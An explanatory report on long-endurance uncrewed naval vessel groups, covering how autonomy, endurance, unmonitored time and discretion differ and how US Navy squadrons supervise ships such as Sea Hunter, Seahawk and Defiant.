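# Long-endurance uncrewed naval vessel groups and how much they decide for themselves

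## What is a group of uncrewed naval vessels, and who or what controls it?

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship that operates without people aboard, steered remotely by a person or by its own software. Navies want USVs mostly for work that would exhaust a crew or might get them killed or captured. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), a USV can also cost less than a crewed ship because it doesn't need room for people and the equipment that keeps them alive.

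Navies have begun to operate USVs in groups, some of which can stay at sea for days or weeks. Most flying weapons last minutes or hours. The closest equivalent among them is the loitering munition, which waits over an area before it strikes a target and destroys itself. Whoever launches one can usually watch its whole flight. Few people can watch a naval group continuously for three weeks, so these groups raise a separate question about who is in charge.

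### Boats, ships and groups

USVs range from craft that two people could lift to ships longer than the width of a football pitch. For the purposes of control, it is useful to group them by where they start their journeys. Small USVs can go to sea aboard a crewed ship, which launches them to extend its reach. Some are cheap enough to lose, and explosive boats are designed to be destroyed in use. A US Navy commodore told Fletcher (2026) that the service went from four small USVs to hundreds within 2025 (*US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*).

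The US Navy's medium USVs are ocean-going uncrewed ships that sail from a pier rather than from another ship's deck. The first two, Sea Hunter and Seahawk, are each nearly 135 feet (about 41 metres) long. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2023) described a larger class that the Navy also planned, with ships of 200 to 300 feet and 1,000 to 2,000 tons.

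The official names have changed considerably. In 2025 the Navy merged its medium and large programmes into the Modular Attack Surface Craft. In March 2026 it closed that programme and opened a "family of systems" under the old medium label, according to Military Times' *US Navy launches new Golden Fleet-era USV program, terminates old one* (2026). Six months later, after tests at sea, the Navy announced plans to buy 30 medium USVs from three firms, according to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026). "Medium USV" is therefore the current name, and it covers designs quite unlike Sea Hunter.

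In this report, several USVs form a group only when a group controller shares out work among them. The controller can be a person, a team, software, or a mix of these. Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, divides autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms (vehicles that carry weapons) and operational systems, which would take over planning that commanders and their staffs now do. A group controller sits between a platform and an operational system because it directs more than one vessel but does not run a campaign.

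### Forms of control and kinds of autonomy

There are roughly three levels of human control over an uncrewed vessel. Under remote steering, a person makes each choice and the vessel carries it out. Under supervised autonomy, software chooses and acts while a person watches and can overrule it. Under unsupervised autonomy, software chooses and acts, and nobody is able to step in.

Writers on weapons use a parallel vocabulary in which a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) helped to establish these terms. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for a person's decision before it fires. With a human on the loop, according to Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, the weapon can fire without approval, and the person can stop it from firing again. Having a human on the loop therefore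 doesn't guarantee that someone can prevent the first shot.

These are forms of control, and they leave open what the software is controlling. For a naval group it helps to separate three things that software might do:

- Navigation autonomy is the ability to steer safely: to hold a course, avoid collisions and keep off the rocks.
- Mission autonomy is the ability to choose and assign tasks, such as which boat investigates an unknown ship and which ones cover the space it leaves.
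- Engagement autonomy is the ability to select and attack targets.

A vessel can have one without the others. Seahawk is a good case. Its builder, Leidos, claims that the ship avoids collisions, steers around restricted areas and has reached commanded waypoints without GPS, as ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026) reports. All of that is navigation, and the word "commanded" matters: somebody else picked the waypoints. Nor did Seahawk have anything to shoot with when the Navy took delivery in 2021, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. (In October 2026, with the ship at sea alongside an aircraft carrier, the acting Navy secretary invited an audience to "imagine having more guns out there". The Navy has not released details of what Seahawk now carries.)

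*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides the subject into five functions: mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability and management of the machine's own health. Mobility and targeting correspond closely to navigation and engagement. Health management is not a separate kind in the three-part division used here, though it matters more on a long voyage than on a short flight because no engineer is aboard to notice a failing bearing.

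An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, argues that people use "autonomy" for three independent things: the relationship between human and machine, the type of decision that the machine takes over, and the machine's complexity. A more complex machine does not necessarily have more freedom to act, though the two are easily confused. A contact mine is among the simplest weapons, but it detonates without human approval. A medium USV may have very sophisticated software and be authorised only to avoid other ships.

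### Loose words

"Uncrewed" sometimes describes a goal rather than how a vessel currently sails. The US Navy's Overlord ships, which are large test vessels, have sailed with a small crew aboard. In its 2023 report, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Navy's planned large USVs "might be more accurately described as optionally or lightly manned ships". Congress evidently noticed the ambiguity too, because in December 2025 it barred the Navy from contracting to build the first Modular Attack Surface Craft until the Navy secretary certified that the vessels would be "purpose-built unmanned vessels", with no support systems for humans.

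The term "autonomous" can be even more misleading. In 2021 an Overlord ship called Nomad travelled 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to the West Coast, 98 percent of it "in autonomous mode", according to the US Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021). The same announcement notes that the ship went through the Panama Canal in manual mode. Because the percentage is based on distance, a mile of empty Pacific counts as much as a mile of crowded canal. Sailors in San Diego also monitored and controlled the voyage throughout, with the ability "to change missions in situ", as the programme's manager put it in Seapower's *SCO Plans for Overlord USV Transfer to Navy in January*. In the terms above, Nomad had navigation autonomy under supervision, and its controller was the team ashore that gave it its mission. The voyage was an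 achievement, but a reader who saw only "98 percent autonomous" could think the ship decided more for itself than it did.

Civilian regulators use the word "autonomous" just as broadly. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The IMO's definition covers ships with automation and a crew on board, ships under remote control, and ships that make decisions independently. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* points to an apparent contradiction in the code, which treats a ship as autonomous if at least some functions run without human intervention, yet requires human oversight and control. Much of the contradiction goes away if we distinguish how a ship is controlled from which functions are controlled, since a ship can steer without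 anyone's intervention while a person supervises it.

Reports of autonomy also mix different kinds of evidence. Some describe a design, as when a Leidos executive said that Seahawk's machinery was designed to run for months without maintenance or a crew. Others describe an event, such as Sea Hunter's 2026 voyage of more than 2,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to California, which the company says the ship made autonomously. Still others describe what a vessel did while people operated it. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) calls Seahawk an autonomous vessel and also reports, from a Leidos release, that the carrier's personnel "operated" it during an exercise that year. Both statements can be true, but such an exercise is weak evidence of what Seahawk would do with nobody operating it.

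### A week with four boats

In a hypothetical patrol, four armed uncrewed boats guard the approach to a harbour for seven days. A team ashore draws a box on the chart, tells the group to identify everything that enters it, and decides itself whether to fire.

The boats divide the box into four lanes and start moving. On the third day an unknown vessel appears at the northern edge. The software sends the nearest boat to look and shifts the other three to cover the empty lane. On the fifth day one boat's engine runs hot, so the software gives that boat the shortest lane and enlarges the rest. Throughout, nobody ashore steers the boats or tells any particular boat where to go.

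On the sixth night, a fast craft heads straight for the group. The software classifies it as a possible attacker, turns a camera on it, sends the pictures ashore and waits. An officer asks for another angle from a second boat. The new pictures show a harbour pilot's launch, so the officer holds fire.

Over 168 hours, the software has made hundreds of small steering decisions and a few dozen about which vessel goes where, all under supervision, but none to fire. This group has navigation autonomy and mission autonomy but no engagement autonomy. If the radio link had failed on the sixth night, the weapons would have stayed locked.

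The officer's control depends partly on being able to ask for the second angle. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) proposes that a person really controls a weapon only when she makes an informed, conscious decision and has enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon must also have been designed and tested for effective control, and she must be trained to use it. An officer who approves every suggestion on the screen from one blurred picture would not meet this standard, even though she would formally count as "in the loop".

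### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

How long these boats can stay out, how long they are on their own, and how long they decide for themselves are three different quantities. People tend to assume that boats able to stay out for weeks are on their own for that time, and therefore decide for themselves throughout it.

Endurance is how long a vessel can operate without refuelling, repair or recovery. The definition includes repair because a breakdown, such as a seized pump, can end a patrol even when the vessel has plenty of fuel. Janes' *Unmanned Sea Vehicle*, part of a defence publisher's reference data, defines endurance slightly more narrowly, as the time a vehicle can operate under its own power, and sorts vehicles into bands from under a tenth of a day to more than 60 days.

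Unmonitored time is mission time during which no person is both watching the group and able to intervene. If the only person watching can see a live picture but cannot get an order through, the time is unmonitored. The longest gap is the longest single stretch of unmonitored time in a mission.

Discretion is the range of choices a controller may make without a person's approval (or a superior's, if the controller is a person), weighted by their possible consequences. Software that may choose among a thousand routes across open water has less discretion in this sense than software that may choose only whether to fire.

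Suppose each of the four boats has an endurance of 30 days. The team ashore could run the same seven-day patrol in several ways.

| How the team runs the patrol | Unmonitored time | Longest gap | What software may do without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch day and night | 0 hours | 0 hours | Steer, assign boats |
| Leave the desk for 8 hours every night | 56 hours | 8 hours | Steer, assign boats |
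| Watch day and night, except for one 48-hour radio silence | 48 hours | 48 hours | Steer, assign boats |
| Watch day and night, but let the boats fire on anything that comes within 500 metres | 0 hours | 0 hours | Steer, assign boats, fire |

Endurance is 30 days in every row, while the other values vary. During radio silence, which navies call emission control, the boats stop transmitting so that an enemy cannot find them by their signals. This produces less total unmonitored time than leaving the desk empty at night, but its longest gap is six times as long, and a mistake early in that gap can grow for two days before anyone sees it. The patrol with the most discretion is monitored throughout, but the person watching may still be too late to stop the first shot.

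When a vessel loses contact with its operators, what it does depends heavily on instructions that people wrote beforehand. This programmed response, called lost-link behaviour, may be to stop, go home or carry on. A boat programmed to go home after ten minutes without contact decides very little for itself, however much fuel it has left.

Still, when a group of vessels can stay out longer, its controller may in practice get more time without review, longer gaps in contact and more discretion. A week is longer than any one person's shift, and keeping an unbroken watch for a month is expensive. Radio links have more chances to fail on a longer mission. Orders also fit the situation less well as days pass, so a commander may write them more broadly and leave more to whatever is directing the boats. On the other hand, ships are slow, which often leaves time to call someone, and a boat that stays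 out three extra weeks under the same narrow rules gets no new permissions. Which effect is stronger depends partly on engineering and partly on what navies choose to allow, so the link between endurance and discretion has to be checked against the evidence.

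## How long can the vessels stay at sea without people?

Public figures for how long an uncrewed vessel can stay at sea range from about a day to a year. The longest are design goals, and the voyages that navies and builders have reported are much shorter. In the table below, the figures for flying weapons, the Magura and the GARC are only rough, because they come from manufacturers' rounded numbers or from dividing estimated range by cruising speed.

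| System | Designed | Demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 300, a short-range US loitering munition | About 15 to 20 minutes | Flights of minutes in Ukraine |
| Harop, a long-range Israeli loitering munition | Up to 9 hours | Combat use, with few details of flight times |
| Shahed-136, an Iranian one-way attack drone | Roughly 10 hours | Flights of several hours across Ukraine |
| Magura V5, a Ukrainian attack boat | Up to 60 hours | One-way trips that probably took most of a day |
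| GARC, a 16-foot US Navy boat | Perhaps a day or two at cruising speed | Few public details of long runs |
| MARTAC T38, a 38-foot US boat | Over 2,400 nautical miles (25 days, if at 4 knots) | 8 days |
| Sea Hunter | About 35 days at 12 knots | Up to 50 days at a time, according to the commander of its unit |
| USX-1 Defiant, a 180-foot US test ship | Up to a year, or 90 days, depending on the source | About 5 days on its first ocean passage |

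The short times at the top of the table are for munitions, and other aircraft can fly for much longer. A Reaper, the US military's best-known armed drone, can fly for about 27 hours, and the larger Global Hawk for more than 30. In 2022 a Zephyr, a solar-powered aircraft built by Airbus, stayed up for 64 days, longer than any voyage in the table, with a payload of only a few kilograms. An aircraft has to carry about that little to stay up that long. A munition has to be small and cheap enough to throw away, so its designers have little reason to give up payload for longer flights.

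### Why boats last longer

A boat can stop its engines and drift while its cameras and radios keep working, whereas an aeroplane has to burn energy to stay up.

A ship also saves a lot of fuel by going slowly. Most ships have displacement hulls, which push through the water instead of skimming over it. At moderate speeds, the water's resistance rises roughly with the square of speed. Power is resistance multiplied by speed, so propulsion power rises roughly with the cube. At half speed, a ship needs about an eighth of the propulsion power, so the same fuel lasts about eight times as long and takes it about four times as far.

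Sea Hunter can carry 40 tons of fuel and cover 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots, according to Fortune (2016). A knot is one nautical mile per hour, so the trip would take 833 hours, or just under 35 days. Using all its fuel over that time, the ship would burn about 48 kilograms an hour. A marine diesel needs roughly 0.21 kilograms for each kilowatt-hour, which puts the ship's average power at about 225 kilowatts, or 300 horsepower, as much as some family cars have.

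Not all of that power goes to the propellers. Radars, computers, radios and cooling pumps draw electricity at any speed, and naval engineers call this demand the hotel load. If *E* is the usable energy in the tank, *v* the speed, *k* a constant for the hull and *H* the hotel load, then the time at sea is:

*T* = *E* / (*kv*³ + *H*)

As the ship slows, *kv*³ falls quickly while *H* stays constant. Suppose 25 of Sea Hunter's 225 kilowatts are hotel load (the real figure isn't public).

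| Speed | Days at sea if all power fell with the cube of speed | Days at sea with a constant 25-kilowatt load |
|---|---|---|
| 12 knots | 35 | 35 |
| 8 knots | 117 | 93 |
| 6 knots | 278 | 156 |
| 4 knots | 938 | 241 |

Because the electronics draw power constantly, even a ship that never moved would run out of fuel after about 310 days. Below about 5 knots, slowing down reduces the ship's range, because the electronics keep using fuel while the ship covers little distance.

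A claim by Sea Hunter's builder, Leidos, offers a rough check. A Leidos manager told the U.S. Naval Institute that the ship could go from San Diego to Sydney and back at 8 knots, then to Yokosuka in Japan, and still have fuel for another 1,243 miles. Along the shortest sea routes, that adds up to about 19,000 nautical miles, or 99 days. This is close to the example's 93 days at the same speed, so a load of 25 kilowatts is at least plausible. But the 10,000-mile range and the Sydney route are promoters' claims, not logs of voyages, and the formula leaves out headwinds, growth on the hull and the poor efficiency of diesels at low power.

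The T38 Devil Ray, a catamaran that can exceed 50 knots, shows the same trade-off in a much smaller boat. Its maker, MARTAC (2026), reports that one spent 192 hours off California on a "completely autonomous mission", averaging just over 4 knots. Staff at the Navy test range that owns the boat operated it. It went about 400 nautical miles offshore, held station there and came back with nobody aboard and no escort, according to Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026). Waves reached 10 feet. For two days the boat ran on one engine at a time, alternating between them, which MARTAC describes as a deliberate way to save fuel.

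The result is useful because eight days is a long time for a 38-foot boat, and the sea was sometimes rough. But it is a single run reported by the manufacturer, and MARTAC doesn't say how closely the range's staff watched from shore. The mission is therefore evidence of endurance and navigation, but it provides little evidence of how long the boat can operate unmonitored.

Solar power removes much of the fuel problem for a very slow boat. US Navy engineers launched Lightfish, a small solar-powered USV, from a boat ramp in South Carolina on 30 June 2025 and recovered it in Portugal on 9 September (Hagen, 2025, *Success at Sea*). It covered about 4,000 miles in 71 days, an average of around 2 knots, including several days of loitering while it waited for its slot in port. (A photo caption on the same page calls it a "roughly 90-day crossing", which doesn't fit the dates.) Nobody touched the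 boat on the way. At the end it needed a little fuel for its backup generator, a few minor repairs and the removal of dozens of barnacles.

Engineers and naval watch centres still monitored Lightfish around the clock, and one fleet handed control to another at least twice a day. If the watch worked as Hagen describes, the boat was never unmonitored during its 71 days at sea. A Navy lieutenant who met it in Portugal said that "people tend to underestimate just how manned unmanned operations are".

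A ship that has to keep up with a fleet must go much faster than two knots. TWZ's *Navy's Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again* reports that in 2026 the Navy asked for its new medium USVs to have a range of at least 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with a 25-ton load. A ship that just met this requirement could run at that speed for 100 hours, or just over four days. It could stay out much longer at low speed, so an endurance figure means very little without a speed.

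### Why machinery is harder than fuel

Fuel for 35 days is only useful if the engine can run that long. On a crewed ship, engineers clean filters, top up oil, tighten fittings and switch to the spare pump when the main one sounds wrong. These are mostly small jobs, but an engine can stop if nobody does them. In *ONR - Large USV Requirements*, the Office of Naval Research asked for a large USV that could go 30 days, and ideally 90, without maintenance by people. Its example of such maintenance was changing over the strainers that keep dirt out of the oil and fuel. Sea Hunter's programme had required 60 to 90 days.

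Staying at sea without people is difficult partly because so many parts have to keep working. If a ship has 20 essential components and no spares, and each component has a 99 percent chance of getting through any given 30 days, the ship has an 82 percent chance of getting through 30 days and a 55 percent chance of getting through 90. Designers can install duplicates, but these take up space and need a system to detect the fault and switch to the backup.

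Accounts of long voyages don't always make clear whether the machinery ran without human help. After Sea Hunter sailed from California to Hawaii and back, TWZ noted that Leidos did not say whether the ship had needed repairs on any of the passages. The 50 days in the table come from the commander's account of a deployment in 2023 and 2024. He described time at sea, which may have included refuelling or repairs.

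In 2021 Congress required the Navy to run engines for 720 hours (30 days) before beginning formal development of large USVs. *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024), from NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships, gives the results. Six industry teams each ran a different system, two with Caterpillar engines, two with Cummins and two with MTU. Nobody could intervene or carry out preventive or corrective maintenance during the 720 hours. All six systems passed, the first in December 2023 and the last in September 2024. NAVSEA said during the test series that an engine qualified for the programme only if it had completed its own run.

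The tests covered more than bare engines. One team included the fuel and lubricating-oil systems, and another connected a diesel engine to the kind of generator that might power a ship's motors. The head of the Navy office in charge said the last test had demonstrated a power system able to "sustain autonomous operations for 30 days without maintenance".

The tests are limited evidence of how long a vessel can stay at sea without people, because "autonomous" here means that an engine ran unattended. The last test took place at a truck company's site in Utah, hundreds of miles from the sea, and the first was also on land, according to NAVSEA. An engine on a stand isn't exposed to rolling, salt air or weed that can block its cooling-water intake. The tests also didn't cover the steering gear, hull, sensors or navigation software, and a failure in any of these can end a voyage.

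One successful run is also weak evidence of how often an engine fails. An engine that breaks down at random, on average once every 30 days, would still pass a 30-day test 37 percent of the time, but it would run through a 90-day mission without a breakdown only 5 percent of the time. The tests ruled out engines that reliably need attention within a month. They could not show that a given engine will nearly always last one month, let alone three.

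The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 replaced the 2021 rule with one that applies to each purchase. Section 122, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces, covers medium and large USVs. The Navy may not sign a contract for detailed design or construction unless the contract requires a demonstration of at least 720 continuous hours without maintenance or repair. It may not accept delivery until the Navy secretary certifies that the demonstration succeeded. Until then, the Navy must cap its financing payments at 90 percent for small businesses and 80 percent for other contractors.

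The new rule has more force than the old one because a builder that fails the test can't hand over its ships. But the builder may demonstrate "any of" two systems, the main propulsion or the electrical supply, so on a plain reading either one is enough. The test may also take place on land, provided that the equipment matches what will go into the vessel. A builder could therefore satisfy section 122 without sending a complete ship to sea for 30 days.

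The Navy is buying 30 medium USVs from three firms at an average of $40 million each, and the first are due before the end of fiscal 2027, according to Ceder (2026), *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*. Seven companies had completed an initial round of tests at sea. If the Navy applies section 122 as written, the three firms will have to complete their 720-hour demonstrations before those deliveries.

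### Defiant and the year at sea

The most ambitious attempt to solve the maintenance problem is the No Manning Required Ship programme (NOMARS), run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which set out to design a ship that nobody would ever board at sea. In 2020 DARPA funded seven preliminary studies, some of them on software that monitors a ship's health and adapts to faults, according to Naval Technology's *NOMARS Programme, US*. In 2022 it chose a design by Serco, which became USX-1 Defiant. The ship has no bunks, galley or passageways, which saves space and reduces drag but leaves nowhere for an engineer to work during a voyage. DARPA's running log of the project, *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, calls reliability "the new hardest problem" once there are no people aboard.

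DARPA aims for Defiant to operate at sea for up to a year without human intervention. In November 2026 Arc, a supplier, gave a figure of up to 90 days (MarineLink, *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant*, 2026). Neither organisation explains the difference. DARPA may mean the life of the design with refuelling and Arc may mean a single mission, but that is a guess.

For Defiant to do useful work for a year, somebody has to refuel it, and its endurance as defined in this report ends each time that happens. Naval Technology gives the ship's range as 7,000 nautical miles, which would take about a month to cover at the 9 knots or so of its first ocean passage. To spread that distance over 90 days, Defiant would have to average just over 3 knots. Over a year, it would have to average 0.8 knots, which is slower than many ocean currents.

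DARPA therefore developed a way to refuel a ship with nobody on board. Normally the refuelling ship passes a light line to the other ship, whose sailors haul in the hose and connect the probe at its end to a receiver on deck. For NOMARS, only the refuelling ship needs people. DARPA first tried the equipment in December 2024 with two of the Navy's Overlord test ships, Ranger and Mariner. DARPA reports that it repeated the exercise in September 2025 with Defiant itself, using a crewed vessel called Melissa C as the refueller. Melissa C's crew passed the line, connected the probe and pumped water in place of fuel. The demonstration suggests that Defiant need not return to port for fuel, though it must meet a crewed ship every month or so.

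Defiant's sea trial was supposed to show whether its machinery could last at sea. In early 2025, DARPA planned a demonstration lasting several months that spring, according to WorkBoat (2025), but the ship did not reach the Pacific until 4 September. It sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington state to Port Hueneme, California, in five days, then spent about a week there on tests. Besides the refuelling, it reached nearly 20 knots in a straight line, and it docked and left harbour several times under its own software.

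On 17 September DARPA announced that Defiant was back at sea to continue its "extended demonstration of reliability and endurance". By the end of the month the ship was in port at Long Beach after covering about 1,000 more nautical miles, so this second outing can't have lasted more than two weeks. Engineers made changes over the winter "to improve reliability and robustness", and the ship returned to the water in February 2026. DARPA's *System Improvements Testing Underway* (2026) dates the latest entry in the agency's log to 27 March, when Defiant was going through final acceptance trials of its navigation and machinery-control software.

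The reported total for the autumn is about 2,100 nautical miles in two passages, which is respectable for a new kind of ship. The month-long gap between setting out and the shipyard doesn't prove that anything broke. But both the year and the 90 days remain goals. DARPA's log had no newer entry in late November 2026, eight months later, and the power equipment is still changing. Arc has yet to install its electrical system, which is meant to correct faults by itself and let operators start high-voltage equipment remotely, a job that once took a technician. A separate trial of four new 200-kilowatt generators on board is due in 2027, according to Daigle (2026), *USX-1 Defiant USV chosen as platform for KARNO power-gen sea trial*.

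## How do the US Navy's squadrons use and supervise their vessels?

The US Navy has three squadrons for uncrewed surface vessels, all in southern California. Squadron 1 dates from 2022 and operates the ocean-going prototypes, as Williams reported in *Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron One Holds Change of Command Ceremony* (2025). Squadrons 3 and 7 work with small boats. The Navy created Squadron 7 in April 2025, according to Millar's *Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 7 Established!* (2026).

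| Squadron | Base | Known divisions | Vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Port Hueneme | 11, 12 and probably 13 | Sea Hunter, Seahawk, Ranger, Mariner |
| 3 | San Diego | 31, 32 and 33 | GARCs, at least in Division 32 |
| 7 | San Diego | None named when it began | Small USVs, including GARCs |

The captain of a crewed warship is aboard and answers for whatever the ship does, but the USV squadrons have to arrange command differently. An officer with the rank of commander leads each squadron, and a more junior officer leads each division. In January 2026, three lieutenants took over Divisions 31, 32 and 33, reporting to Squadron 3's commander (Alfaro, 2026, *Commanders of Unmanned Surface Vessel Divisions 31,32,33 Assume Command*). On a destroyer, a lieutenant would usually run a single department.

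A division can operate more than one vessel. Division 12's first commanding officer led his team in operating both Ranger and Sea Hunter, and the team also supported Defiant's sea trials (Davidson, *Commander of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 concludes early command tour*, 2026). Part of the job is to work out tactics for vessels that have few established ones. When Seahawk moved from experimental work to the fleet in April 2026, the transfer documents placed it with Squadron 1's commander, Timothy Boston (Eshleman, *Seahawk Unmanned Surface Vessel Transferred to Fleet During Signing Ceremony*, 2026). None of these announcements names a captain for an individual vessel. In this report's terms, the group controller is usually a team led by an officer.

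That officer doesn't necessarily choose the mission. The squadrons belong to a headquarters whose job is to "man, train, and equip" forces for fleet commanders, who decide what those forces do at sea. A vessel can therefore answer to different commanders in port and on deployment.

The Navy has also begun to train specialists, with a new career path for officers and a new enlisted trade, robotics warfare specialist, that covers operation and maintenance. Millar lists "mission autonomy" and "navigation autonomy" separately among the subjects these specialists are supposed to master. Squadron 7's mission statement refers to working in a "bandwidth-limited or denied environment", meaning with poor radio contact or none. This is what the Navy wants the squadron to be able to do, not evidence that a group has operated for long without contact.

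### From trailing submarines to crossing oceans

DARPA built Sea Hunter, the Navy's first medium USV, for the Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) programme. The programme aimed to follow a submarine for long periods without committing a crewed warship. The design called for nobody aboard and "only sparse supervisory control throughout deployment", according to Shephard Media's *Sea Hunter in new performance trials*.

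Sparse supervision suits trailing a submarine because the submarine can turn at any moment, and the ship behind it has to respond whether or not anyone ashore is watching. The decisions that most need a person, such as which submarine to follow and whether to continue into another country's waters, come up less often. The software would need navigation autonomy and a narrow form of mission autonomy, but not permission to attack. Later public accounts of Sea Hunter mostly describe long voyages and fleet exercises, so they are weak evidence that it can trail a submarine for weeks with little supervision.

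The Navy started preparing its own sailors for large USVs by putting them in a control room. In 2020 Captain Hank Adams was planning an experiment in which sailors ashore would command an Overlord ship for several weeks, according to USNI News' *USV, UUV Squadrons Testing Out Concepts Ahead of Delivery of Their Vehicles* (2020). He wanted to learn how command should work and what sailors needed to be able to do with the control software.

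The Overlord ships are based on vessels that supply offshore oil rigs. Ranger went from the Gulf of Mexico to California in October 2020, and Nomad followed in May and June 2021. Seapower reported that sailors in San Diego supervised both voyages, which followed advance plans. When a route is planned, the software has little to decide about the mission, but it still has to avoid other ships.

The Navy says Nomad travelled 98 percent of its distance in autonomous mode, which leaves about 88 nautical miles of manual steering. The Panama Canal is about 44 miles long, so it probably accounts for half of that. The other half could easily be harbour approaches, which would mean that software steered in open water and people took over in tight places. But it could also be that somebody had to take over 44 times in the open ocean, for a mile each time. The Navy's figure doesn't include the number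 of takeovers, which would distinguish the two cases.

The Pentagon office that developed Nomad and Ranger counted 28,982 nautical miles in autonomous mode for the two ships together, according to Seapower's *SCO Transfers Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessels to U.S. Navy*. The navigation software was therefore used extensively, but the figure doesn't show how closely people watched. It also excludes manual miles, so we can't use it to calculate what share of the total distance the ships sailed autonomously.

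A larger test began in August 2023, when Sea Hunter, Seahawk, Ranger and Mariner left California for the western Pacific. They visited Japan and Australia and covered a combined 46,651 nautical miles before the deployment ended in January 2024. Commander Jeremiah Daley, who led the unit, told reporters that the ships operated "almost exclusively" in autonomous mode during stretches of up to 50 days at sea, according to Navy Times' *US Navy's four unmanned ships return from Pacific deployment* (2024).

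Other accounts are vaguer. U.S. 3rd Fleet's *Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 Concludes as Unmanned Surface Vessels Return to Homeport* (2024) reports that the ships "navigated primarily by autonomous systems". DefenseScoop's *Cadre of advanced Navy robo ships transit the Pacific* (2023) describes the outward crossing as mostly autonomous, "with little help from humans". "Primarily" could mean 60 percent or 99 percent. These accounts leave out how many people kept watch, how long their shifts were and how often they took over.

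It is unclear how many of the ships had no one aboard. Breaking Defense (2024) called Daley's team "the operational unit controlling the four vessels", which identifies who was responsible but not where everyone was. DefenseScoop later reported that Daley returned to port "with a small crew" and the two larger ships, Mariner and Ranger. The crew may have been aboard those ships, but the wording is ambiguous.

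An earlier claim by Leidos makes that reading more plausible. According to Defence Connect's *Leidos autonomous vessels hit three world circumnavigations*, the company said Sea Hunter was the Navy's only autonomous ship longer than 40 feet approved to operate for more than 24 hours without a crew. If that was still true in 2023, the other three ships needed people aboard on any passage longer than a day, though the Navy may have approved more ships by then. Either way, "50 days in autonomous mode" doesn't mean the ships spent 50 days without people aboard or without supervision.

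Leidos now claims more than 200,000 nautical miles and 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation for its vessels and software, ExecutiveBiz reported. That is an average of about 14 knots, faster than the 12 knots at which Sea Hunter's range is usually quoted. Faster ships may account for much of the total, or the two figures may not cover the same voyages. The hours equal only about 580 days, spread over several ships and more than a decade.

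### Seahawk joins a carrier group

In autumn 2026 Seahawk became the first medium USV to deploy with a carrier strike group, leaving California with the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts. The Straits Times dates the carrier's departure to late September, and The Maritime Executive dates it to 8 October.

Plummer (2026) reports in *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* that staff from Destroyer Squadron 23 aboard the carrier Theodore Roosevelt trained with USV Division 13 in April 2026. A destroyer squadron's staff normally helps to direct a carrier's escorts, so the exercise suggests that the Navy wanted to fit the uncrewed vessel Seahawk into the existing chain of command. The article doesn't specify whether the staff steered Seahawk themselves or asked Division 13 to do so.

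Seahawk also practised taking fuel from a Navy oiler off California. Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment* quotes Captain Garrett Miller, who commands the group that oversees USV development, as saying "It can't be an anchor". The article doesn't make clear whether anyone was aboard Seahawk to handle the hose.

Miller had good reason to worry about speed. Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer at the Hudson Institute, expects Seahawk to have trouble keeping up when the carrier moves fast, according to Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*. He says Seahawk has very long endurance, but also thinks medium USVs might need to refuel more often than the other ships in the group. Both can be true because endurance depends heavily on speed.

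Miller expects Seahawk to widen the area the strike group can observe. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, thought the Navy probably wasn't ready to have the ship fire weapons on this deployment, though it might study how the ship could carry them. The Navy didn't answer Breaking Defense's questions about what it wanted to test.

The best public description of how people control the ship comes from its manufacturer, Leidos. ON&T's *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC* (2026) reproduces a list from Leidos that includes remote control and the ability to switch to another communications path if one fails, so that a person stays in control. Leidos also says that Seahawk operates within the strike group's command system. So in the published design, people supervise the ship's navigation, and its orders come from people in or connected to the group.

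Public accounts of the deployment don't establish where Seahawk's operators sit. The Straits Times reported that the Roosevelt's personnel operated Seahawk during the 2026 Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), a large multinational exercise near Hawaii. But the Leidos text in ON&T lists Sea Hunter as the only medium USV there. Someone may have confused the two ships, or RIMPAC with the carrier's training off California, so the report is weak evidence that the carrier has a control station for Seahawk. Public accounts also don't establish whether technicians are aboard, who watches at night or how often people have intervened.

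A successful Seahawk deployment would provide little evidence about long periods without review if the vessel stayed close to the carrier. Sailors on other ships could see it, communicate with it over short-range radio and send a boarding party when something broke, and few uncrewed ships have so many people nearby. Clark suggests that Seahawk could work far from the carrier as a remote sensor, and Martin expects the Navy to compare a position close in with one over the horizon. Results from the distant position would be much more informative, particularly if the Navy published the longest gap in monitoring.

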